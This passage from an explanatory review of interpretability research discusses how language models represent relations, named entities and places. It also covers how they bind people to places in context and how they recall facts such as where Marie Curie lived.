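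At the other extreme, switching off 50,000 neurons for headquarters (6 percent of the total) brought accuracy close to zero on all twelve relations. A set this large probably includes neurons that the model needs to produce any sensible answer. For occupation, the model still got about 20 percent of questions right with 50,000 neurons off.

Common facts also seem more likely to survive the loss of neurons. Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in Dolma, an open collection of text that is probably similar to Llama-2's training data. In most relations, the facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons were more common than those that did not, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. A test of residence neurons should therefore include obscure people as well as famous ones.

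### Shared neurons and the problem of wording

Some relations share many neurons. In the smaller model, the sets for "mother" and "father" have 2,053 neurons in common, perhaps partly because the two relations concern many of the same people. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position share 297, although these two relations have almost no people in common. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 11.

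Relations can also interfere with each other. In both models, switching off the neurons for a company's CEO slightly improved answers about headquarters. Switching off the landmark-country neurons improved answers about continents in the smaller model but made them worse in the larger one, even though both models learned from the same data. A residence neuron found in one model may therefore not have a counterpart in another, even a closely related one.

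Liu and colleagues used the same ranking to find neurons for concepts such as "city" and "company", with prompts that paired a subject with an unrelated phrase, as in "Lincoln has a". In the larger model, the headquarters neurons overlapped noticeably with those for "city", and the CEO neurons with those for "company". But most neurons belonged only to a relation or only to a concept, which is some evidence that the model represents relations and concepts separately.

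"Person" is the concept that matters most for the first slot of the template, but the evidence for a unit that represents it is weak. The neurons for "person" overlapped little with those for relations such as "mother". When Liu and colleagues switched off the "person" neurons in the larger model, accuracy on questions about people barely changed. The model may simply spread the concept over many more neurons, but the result leaves no clear candidate for a unit that means "a person, whoever it is".

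The study's main weakness is that its questions used only one or two English phrasings for each relation, and just one for headquarters. A neuron that responds to the word "headquarters" would get a perfect score. Switching it off could also affect the new questions, because they contain the same word.

Translations provide a partial check. Neurons found with English questions usually mattered for questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too, so many of them probably respond to more than English wording. The landmark-country neurons in the larger model were an exception, because switching them off eliminated every correct answer in English but not in German. A better check for residence would be to find the neurons with "lived in" and test them with "made her home in".

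### The relation in attention heads

Since attention has to bring the relation to later words, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tried to read it from what each attention head adds to the residual stream. For a head at position t, this is

contribution = W × (sum over positions j up to t of attention weight on j × value at j)

The value at j is the information the head takes from that position, and the fixed matrix W writes the result to the stream. Since the contribution is a sum, we can separate out the part that comes from any one word.

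Popovič and Färber gave the model a text with two names blanked out and had it rewrite the text with the names filled in. They measured the contributions just before it wrote the second name. In a sentence about residence, that would be at "in", before "Paris". The model had already read the version with blanks, so it could also use words that come after the second name.

They then trained a linear classifier on the separate contributions of the heads, using five examples of each relation. It distinguished five relations with 90 to 91 percent accuracy in three Llama models and a Qwen model, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 75 and 87 percent when they used the model's full state at the same point instead. It was about 65 percent when they used only what each head took from the last token of the first name.

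Most of the signal for the relation therefore seems to come from the words around the name, as one would expect if the model represents the relation separately from the person. The comparison is imperfect because the model sometimes attended to a different name for the same thing. In a sentence about Jörmungandr, also called the World Serpent, the dataset had marked "World Serpent", but the classifier's evidence came from "Jörmungandr".

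The average F1 for choosing among sixteen relations was between 0.67 and 0.72. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 for individual relations ranged from 0.99 for a star's constellation to 0.40 for "part of". The two relations closest to geography scored fairly high, with 0.90 for what a bridge crosses and 0.79 for the body of water a place is next to. "Spouse", "mother" and "child" scored between 0.41 and 0.48.

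Relations were easier to recognise when they had few possible answers and when the same two things were rarely related in another way. Wikidata, an open database of facts, has 88 different answers for constellations and over 1.2 million for children. Residence was not one of the sixteen relations, but it would probably be among the harder ones to recognise, because it has many possible answers and people often live where they were born, where they work or where they die.

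The classifier could also have relied on telltale words such as "bridge". About half of its positive evidence came from words typical of the relation it chose, but only 5 to 8 percent of its errors appeared to be caused by such words. Even so, a classifier can use information that the model ignores. Popovič and Färber did not change the heads' contributions to see whether the model's answers changed, so their evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than Liu and colleagues'.

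### Neurons for particular names

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for similar neurons in language models and call them entity cells. They chose 200 well-known names, including 48 people and 82 places, and put each in phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded every MLP neuron's activation and converted it to a standard scale:

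z = (activation − average on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation on ordinary prompts

They then scored each neuron by

stability = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with z values of 9 and 11 has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so its stability is 100. One with values of 2 and 18 has the same average but a stability of only 12.5. The neuron with the highest stability is the candidate cell for that name.

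The score can mislead when there are few prompts. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 900, well above the first neuron, even though it responds much less strongly. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per name and say this may make individual results unstable. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will give nearly equal values by luck. Their later tests, which change a neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model, are therefore much better evidence than the ranking.

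In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidate cells were in layers 0 to 5. This may be partly because early layers have mixed in less context, so a neuron can more easily respond the same way after "The origin of" and "The role of". But the score doesn't guarantee this result, because the candidates were more spread out and often deeper in models from other families.

For the first test, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by negative numbers down to −3. This is stronger than switching the cell off because it reverses the cell's output. With Barack Obama's cell at −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a similar test, including 26 of the 48 for people and 56 of the 82 for places.

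In the second test, the researchers supplied a name through its cell alone. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the model an average state for names at that position. They then set the cell for the missing name to a high value. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions.

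With the right neuron, the model answered 63.3 percent of these questions correctly. With the average state alone, or with the neuron for a different name, it answered 1.8 percent correctly. The 63.3 percent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each name, up to 200 times normal, and kept the best. Still, a single neuron was often enough for the model to recall facts about the right person or place.

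The results were much weaker in models from other families:

| Model | Cells that passed the first test (of 200) | Names that also passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some cells may respond to a word rather than to a person or place. One neuron ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy, another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activations at that word. But the cell for Paris was also the top neuron for the city's name in other scripts, so it can't depend on one spelling.

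Marie Curie is not among the 200 names. If she has an entity cell, it would represent her in particular, while the template only requires the subject to be a person. A template unit could detect this from thousands of separate entity cells, but using a signal that people have in common would be simpler.

### Known and unknown names

Many names share a signal for whether the model can recall facts about them. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) looked for this signal in sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

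For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They calculated this for each of the four types and chose the feature whose lowest value was highest, so that it would work for every type. They found a second feature for unknown names in the same way. The best features are in the middle layers and respond at the last token of a name. The feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and "San Francisco", and the one for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and an invented city.

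Strengthening the feature for unknown names made a chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer almost every question, even about a famous player such as LeBron James. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent a date of birth for a made-up player. The effects were smaller in larger models.

Neither feature could fill the person slot of the template, because both respond to cities and films as well as people. But a signal like this could explain why a candidate template feature is active for Marie Curie and inactive for the invented Tom Arkwell. Testing the candidate feature with other famous people would show whether it responds to known names or to Curie in particular.

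### Maps of latitude and longitude

Much of the research on places began with a search for a map inside the model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places and recorded its state x at the last token of each. They then fitted two linear formulas, of the form

latitude = w₁ · x + b₁

longitude = w₂ · x + b₂

For places left out of the fitting, the formulas explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in the true coordinates, depending on model size. A more flexible, nonlinear method did only slightly better. The predictions improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

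Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might represent only countries. Suppose it has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Italy". The formula could then be

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 43 × (in Italy) + ...

This would put both Paris (49 degrees north) and Marseille (43) at 46 degrees, which is close enough to give good results on a map of the whole world. But the map would be in the researchers' formula, not in the model.

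To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the formulas. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the formulas put closer to its correct location than the place itself. In the largest model, the error rose from 7 to 16 percent for places in the omitted country, compared with 50 percent for random guesses. The formulas tended to put an omitted country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents more than a list of countries.

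Later work supports a more modest interpretation. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. These vectors explained 50 to 59 percent of the variation in the coordinates of the same places, without a language model. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Within a country, every method predicted poorly which places lay further north or east.

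Longitude may also need more than a straight line, since the far east and far west of a map meet. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that a model represents longitude as a circle. A circle takes at least two directions, so a single unit could not fully represent it.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activation varied with the location of cities, natural landmarks and buildings. Barenholtz did not examine these neurons. They are evidence that single neurons carry geographical information, but a template requires a different kind of unit. A neuron that is more active for places further north would help to distinguish Oslo from Nairobi, while a unit for the place slot has to distinguish both cities from "poverty".

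### Sparse features for regions and cities

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for geographical patterns without trying to predict coordinates. They gave Mistral-7B about 20,000 place names from Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy and four US states. At three layers, they calculated Moran's I for each number in the model's state. This statistic is high when neighbouring places have similar values and close to zero when there is no spatial pattern.

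Of the 12,288 numbers, 1,841 (15 percent) had a clear pattern. Most were hard to label, though. One was high for both New York State and Northern Ireland, and it also rose gradually from the north of Italy to the south. (De Sabbata and colleagues call these numbers neurons, but they come from the state just before the MLP layer and not from inside it.)

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer. Of these features, 67 (0.2 percent) had a clear spatial pattern. But 99.53 percent of the features were never active on any of the place names, so the 67 make up over 40 percent of the roughly 154 that were.

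Some of the 67 features were much easier to label than the original numbers. One was active for places in Wales, another for southern Italy, and another for large cities such as London, New York and Milan. The feature for Wales is weak evidence, because the prompts named the country, as in "Cardiff, Wales". The prompts for Italy named only the province, so the feature for southern Italy had to group several provinces together. The city feature is the closest to a place slot, but a unit that is most active on large cities would miss most of the places where people live.

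The study was preliminary. Its prompts contained only place names, so it cannot show whether these features are also active in sentences, or whether any of them responds to places in general and nothing else.

### One conjunction or several simpler units

These results suggest that at the last word of "Marie Curie lived in Paris", a neuron for Paris might be active in an early layer. The middle layers could have a feature for a known name, some information about where Paris is, and a signal for the relation that attention has brought from "lived in". If Curie has an entity cell, it would be active three tokens earlier, and attention would have to carry its effects forward. All the parts of the label could therefore be present without a unit for the whole pattern.

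The model would also need far fewer units if it had separate ones for people, relations and places. With 1,000 people, 12 relations and 1,000 places, it would need 2,012 separate units, but 12 million if it had one for every combination. This is an argument against units for whole propositions, such as Marie Curie having lived in Paris, but not against template units. A template unit works for any person and any place, so the model would need only one for each relation, or 12 in all.

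Whether training would produce a template unit probably depends on whether the unit helps predict the next word. Separate units for the relation, the person and the place can each raise a word's score, and their effects add up. A template unit is useful only when the right score for the full pattern differs from that sum. Predicting "until" gives little reason for one, since the word follows "Marie Curie lived in poverty" as naturally as "Marie Curie lived in Paris". A word that is common after the full pattern but rare after any two of its parts would give a better reason.

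A sparse autoencoder could learn a template feature even if the model has none. If the person, relation and place often occur together, as they do in biographies, the autoencoder may learn one combined feature instead of three separate ones because of its sparsity penalty, just as it can learn a single feature for "lived in Paris". A factorial test on the feature's input, before the threshold is applied, can help detect this.

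So far, the evidence favors several simpler units over a single conjunction, mainly because researchers have found candidates for the parts but not for the whole. The evidence is fairly good for relations and for some individual names, but poor for the general categories "person" and "place", which the template needs. However, at least one unit may be a conjunction of the right type, the GPT-2 neuron that a Neuronpedia user described as responding to "resident" in "Campbell resident David D'Amico".

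A more direct test would be to find all three kinds of unit in one model and switch off each kind in turn while the model reads "Marie Curie lived in Paris". A feature that requires all three should become inactive when any one kind is switched off, while a feature that adds up equal contributions from the three should lose about a third of its activation each time.

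## How does a model keep track of who lives where in the text it is reading?

A template feature can signal that somebody lives somewhere, but not who lives where. The table shows how often each of five made-up units would be active in two short texts.

| Unit | "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." | "Alice lives in Bangkok. Bob lives in Paris." |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |
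| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 1 | 1 |
| "person lives in place" | 2 | 2 |

The counts are identical, although the answer to "Where does Bob live?" differs between the texts. Word order would help here, because each place comes right after the person who lives there. But in "Alice and Bob live in Paris and Bangkok respectively", the name closest to "Paris" is Bob's, even though Alice lives there. The model learned nothing about this Alice and this Bob in training, so it has to bind each person to the right place in its activations while it reads.

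### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known account in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They mainly studied the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. A typical text stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to find Bob's country and recall its capital.

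They proposed that the model numbers the pairs and adds a vector for the number, a kind of tag, to its state at both words:

state at "Alice" = Alice + person tag 0

state at "France" = France + place tag 0

state at "Bob" = Bob + person tag 1

state at "Thailand" = Thailand + place tag 1

Each pair of a person and a place has a number, called its binding ID. The person's tag and the place's tag for that number can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the place whose tag matches his.

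To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags. They estimated the difference between the two place tags from 500 samples by subtracting the average state at the first country from the average state at the second. The countries varied across samples, so their contributions mostly cancelled out. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still favoured the original answer.

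| Change to the model's state | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the place tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the person tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the two swaps cancelled out. If the edits had only damaged the model's state, making both would have been worse than making one.

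The tags also mattered more than the words' positions. Attention in these models uses a separate signal for each token's position, so the researchers could swap the two names' apparent positions without changing their tags. This swap barely changed the answers.

In all these texts, each person shared a sentence with the right country, so the tags might just have marked sentences. Feng and Steinhardt therefore also used texts like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". They took the differences between tags from these texts and used them to replace tags in ordinary texts about three people. The model chose the right city 87 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they used differences from the ordinary texts. Random vectors gave 31 percent, about the same as guessing.

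Tags from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80 percent, and tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. The model therefore seems to use much the same tags for many relations, and a tag by itself has little to do with residence.

Mixtures of tags often worked as tags too. The model confused people whose tags were too similar, but could tell them apart when the tags were further apart. So the tags seem to be points in a continuous space, not a fixed set of on-off markers.

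### Reading out who lives where

If matching tags connect people to places, a researcher should be able to use the tags to read the connections. Feng and colleagues did this with their propositional probes on Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

One set of probes detected names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. To connect them, the researchers first moved the tags of both person-country pairs to their midpoint, after which the model chose between the two countries at random. They then looked for small changes to the states at a person and a place that together restored the right answer. Changing the states along the 50 most important directions (out of 5,120) was enough to swap the pairs. For each country, the probe chose the name whose state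 was most similar to the country's along these directions.

Each score is the number of propositions that appear in both the probes' list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. The probes scored 0.99 on simple sentences, 0.90 on short stories and 0.78 on Spanish translations of the stories. They got all six propositions right in 55 percent of the short stories.

With 50 random directions instead, the score on simple sentences fell to 0.33, which is what guessing the connections should give. If three of the six propositions are right, the two lists share three out of nine different propositions, and 3/9 is 0.33. Someone with perfect features for every name and place, plus a perfect template feature, would also have to guess the connections.

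The probes could also be right when the model's answers were wrong. When a text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the score for the model's own answers to simple texts fell from 1.00 to 0.49, while the probes' score stayed at 0.99.

However, Feng and colleagues supplied the relation "LivesIn" themselves rather than reading it from the model. They could give this label to any link between a person and a country because every country in the texts was a country of residence. If a text said that Alice was born in Peru and lives in Laos, the method would produce LivesIn for both countries. It also had trouble when a text involved three people, because the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second pair from the third.

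### A grid of people and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which the type of place no longer gives away the relation. Each person has a birthplace, a city of residence, a city they love and a city they dislike. One of the texts contains these facts:

| | Born in | Lives in | Loves | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
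| Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

GPT-4o mini turned each table into a short story. It wrote 1,000 stories about cities and 1,000 in each of four other domains, such as jobs and the countries where products are made or sold.

The researchers proposed that the model represents each city's position in a grid like this one. Berlin would be in cell (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. They recorded the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at each city, mainly in layer 15, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the cell's two numbers from those states. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. They also tried 13 patterns in which different people had different sets of facts, and the formulas still explained about 95 percent of the variation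 in the numbers.

To find out whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions as analogies. For a text in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, for example, they would give the pair Sean and Perm and ask what goes with Jose. The model has to get the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose".

They then shifted the relation number at the example city by one. In the table above, suppose the question gives Brad and Houston and asks about Gary. Shifting Houston from the second column to the third should make the model favour Chicago, the city that Gary loves, over Berlin. Such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one. Shifting the person's number worked the same way. Large changes along the grid's directions made the model much less accurate, while changes along random directions had little or no effect.

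This is the closest evidence so far to a representation of residence itself, since the model has to separate where Gary lives from where he was born. But residence comes second in Dai and colleagues' examples, so the second column could mean either "lives in" or "the second relation mentioned". When they changed the order of some facts about the second and third people, formulas fitted to the original texts still explained about 80 percent of the variation, so the column doesn't just reflect the order of facts within each person's description. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions, which suggests that a relation's position depends at least partly on its meaning.

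It is less clear that the same grid exists across domains. A formula fitted to one domain often did worse on another. It improved when the researchers added the average difference between the two domains, but they calculated this difference separately for each cell, so the correction could have revealed which cell was correct. They acknowledge that it may contain some of this information.

They also tried the method on a test from Feng and colleagues that depends on where people live. The text describes a nurse living in Singapore and a CEO living in Canada, then gives the gender of the person in each country. The grid method linked the gender to the right job 95 percent of the time when the text fitted stereotypes and 94 percent when it didn't. All the main texts were synthetic, though, and much tidier than real biographies.

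### Order, names and pointers

The tags seem to depend on the order in which a text introduces things. But order alone is not enough for long lists, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for three kinds of information that a model could use to find an answer, and designed pairs of texts for which each kind predicts a different one. Their examples used things like food and drink, but the design is easy to adapt to residence:

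| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, Oslo | Joe, Lima | Pete, Rome | Tim, Cairo | Where does Tim live? |
| Other text | Joe, Oslo | Ann, Rome | Pete, Lima | Tim, Cairo | Where does Ann live? |

Just before the model retrieves an answer, the researchers replaced its state at the end of the original text with its state from the end of the other text. If the patched state contains only "the second pair", the model should answer "Lima". If it contains "the place that goes with Ann", the answer should be "Oslo". If it contains a pointer to Rome, the answer should be "Rome".

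All three happened. In lists of 20 pairs, order was reliable near the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were items close to the right position, as if the model tracked position only roughly.

Names matter most for questions like "Where does Ann live?" When the model reaches "Oslo" in "Ann lives in Oslo", attention can copy Ann's name into the state at "Oslo". "Who lives in Oslo?" is harder, because the state at "Ann" can't include a city that comes later. Instead, the state at "Oslo" contains a pointer to Ann, which the model retrieves when the question mentions Oslo.

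A pointer refers to the answer but does not contain it. When the researchers inserted a pointer to a word that was missing from the original text, the model did not produce that word. It did when they repeated the experiment one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each possible answer:

score = closeness to the indicated position + bonus if it goes with the name + bonus if the pointer leads to it

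"Closeness" follows a bell curve that is wider for positions in the middle of the list. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from exact order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely. They scored lower because they put all the probability on one answer, which is often wrong.

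Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can handle. They gave 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters lists of names and tasks, and recorded how long a list had to be before accuracy fell halfway from its level for a single pair to chance. The lengths ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list they tried. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. A small model could therefore have a good template feature and still mix up the residents in a list of ten.

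### Where the accounts conflict

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) argues that models find a fact by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. Zhou measured how a model's state changes when the question switches from the person in one fact to the person in another, and averaged this change over many texts. He then added the average change to the model's state after it read a question about a new list of four facts. The model answered from the fact that the change was meant to switch it to 84.1 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did this.

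A person's tag depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the names. After "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", a question about Carol put the model in a state typical of the second fact, although Carol is the third name. This happened in 96 to 99 percent of cases. If residence works the same way, two people who live together would share a tag.

List length may explain most of the apparent conflict with the finding that names matter. Zhou used short lists, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that order works well in short lists. Even there, the low figure for Llama means the model may also use other information. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers some support for a mixture of order and names, because it separates the two into different parts of the vectors that attention compares.

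Accounts conflict more sharply over what the state at a place contains. According to Feng and Steinhardt, only the place and its tag affect the answer. But if a model can find Oslo through Ann's name, the state at "Oslo" must also contain something about Ann. Feng and Steinhardt found a similar exception in a multiple-choice task, where the model stored each option's letter directly with the option instead of giving the two a shared tag.

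The accounts also differ on relations. By Zhou's count, "Gary lives in Berlin" would be the sixth fact in the story about Brad, Gary and James, while Dai and colleagues would put it in the second row and second column. Zhou found that a change measured only with "eats" worked almost as well for other relations once he adjusted its size. But he measured the change by subtracting the states for two questions about the same relation, so anything specific to that relation would have cancelled out. His results therefore don't rule out a separate signal for residence.

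Some evidence also supports the grid. Dai and colleagues wrote texts that return to each person or object only after mentioning the others, which changes the order of the facts but not their cells in the grid. Formulas fitted to one arrangement still worked fairly well on another, which would not be expected if the model kept a single count of facts.

### What one feature can carry

When a model reads "Alice lives in Paris", one feature at "Paris" can indicate that somebody lives there, and another can identify the place. Neither needs to change if the resident is Bob instead of Alice.

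A feature could also respond to the tag, but the tag for "second pair" identifies Bob only because the state at "Bob" has a matching tag. In another text, the same tag could belong to Carol. The information about who lives in Paris is therefore split between the activations at two tokens. If the model has also stored Alice's name at "Paris", the whole proposition could be present at one token, but as a combination of features for Alice, residence and Paris.

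A single unit could also respond to only one cell of the grid, such as the second person's residence. Its strongest examples would all be statements about where people live, but the label "person lived in place" would be too broad, because the unit would be inactive for the first person in each text. Dai and colleagues did not look at individual neurons, so it isn't known whether such units exist. Such a unit would become active when the same sentence is moved from first to second position in a list.

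The tag swap can distinguish these possibilities. After the swap, the model answers as if Alice lived in Bangkok, but a feature that responds only to the template should be as active as before at both places. If a feature's activation changes, it responds partly to the tag.

A text may also say that Alice lives in Paris and later that she has moved to Rome. A template feature will still have been active at "Paris". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when the contents of several boxes changed, Llama-3.1-70B kept no consistent, up-to-date list of them at the latest token. The model may similarly have to work out Alice's current home when it reads a question about it, by combining what it stored at "Paris" with what it stored at "Rome".

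## How does a model recall where a person lived when the text does not say?

A capable language model will probably continue "Marie Curie lived in the city of" with "Paris". The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so there is no earlier word to retrieve and no tag to match. The model has to get the city from what it learned in training. (Curie also grew up in Warsaw, so there are at least two correct answers. The examples below treat Paris as the expected one.)

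Most research on this kind of recall uses more clear-cut relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, the country a landmark is in or the owner of a company. The basic problem is the same, because the model has to combine a name with a relation to find a third thing.

### Three steps from the name to the city

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave an account with three steps. For the prompt about Curie, they would be:

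1. At "Curie", the early MLP layers add many things connected with her to the residual stream, perhaps physics, radium, Poland and Paris.
2. Information from "lived in the city of" reaches the last word, "of".
3. In later layers, attention at "of" draws on the state at "Curie" and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

The state at "Curie" is the same whether the sentence continues with "lived in" or "was born in", so the early layers have to supply any information about Curie that the later words might make relevant.

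Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly.

To find out when information moves, the researchers set the attention weights from the last position to certain earlier words to zero and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer can often pass through the next.

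Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject second. The order was the same when the sentence named the relation before the subject.

To study the first step, the researchers multiplied the state at the last token of the name by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words, they measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's tokens included "music", "piano" and "manuscript".

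Most of this came from the early MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to zero at the name, the share fell by about 88 percent. Setting attention output to zero in the same way reduced it by less than 30 percent.

However, a word can be connected with a person without reflecting a fact about them. GPT-2 XL's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Finding "Paris" among the tokens for Curie would therefore be only weak evidence that the model has encoded where she lived.

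For the third step, they checked whether the word that an attention layer promoted most at the last position was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2 percent of the prompts. The same was true of the MLP layers for only 31.3 percent. When they blocked attention to the name, the figure for the attention layers fell to 30.2 percent.

Attention did more than copy the top-ranked word from the state at the name. When an attention layer promoted the answer more than any other word, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in that state on average. Extraction also depended on the first step, because it became up to 50 percent less frequent when attention could use only an early version of the state.

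### One matrix per relation

If the state at "Curie" contains both her birthplace and her city of residence, later layers need a way to read out one without the other. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations a simple formula is a good approximation:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the object. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for every subject.

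As a made-up example, suppose the state at a name has four numbers. The first two represent the birthplace and the last two the city of residence, with (1, 0) for Warsaw and (0, 1) for Paris. Curie's state is then (1, 0, 0, 1). Leaving out b, the two relations could have these matrices:

| Relation | First row of W | Second row of W | W s for Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| lived in | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1), or Paris |
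| born in | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0), or Warsaw |

Real states don't have such neat compartments, but a matrix can read any directions, so the information can be spread over all the numbers.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model instead of training W. Each entry of W measures how much one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. A table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They calculated this table for each of eight subjects, with the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the eight tables to get W. The term b is the average of o − W s.

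The changes this W predicted were in roughly the right directions but too small, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. With the constant, the formula gave the same answer as the model for 59 percent of new subjects on average, up from 43 percent. They counted two answers as the same if the first token matched.

The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations. For 48 percent of them, it reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. It failed almost completely on the CEOs of companies. GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly, but no linear method the researchers tried matched more than 6 percent of the answers. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

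The 47 relations don't include where a person lived. The closest are a company's headquarters and a landmark's country. The "name birthplace" relation belongs to a group about bias, so it presumably tests which country the model associates with a name. Residence also has many possible answers, so it could have the same problem as the CEO relation.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. Four ways of asking for a country's capital gave matches of 84 to 87 percent, and three ways of asking for a person's occupation gave 41 to 46 percent. This suggests that the method captures something about the relation rather than a single template. But the researchers calculated a new W for each wording, so the similar scores don't show that the matrices were the same.

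To check that the model uses this information, they ran the formula backwards. GPT-J says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. To change this to the guitar, they looked for a change in the state at "Davis" that would produce the right change in the output:

change in s = W⁻¹ (o for guitar − o for trumpet)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions, because noise in the weak ones would otherwise dominate. Edits made with this inverse led the model to give the new answer 81 percent of the time on average.

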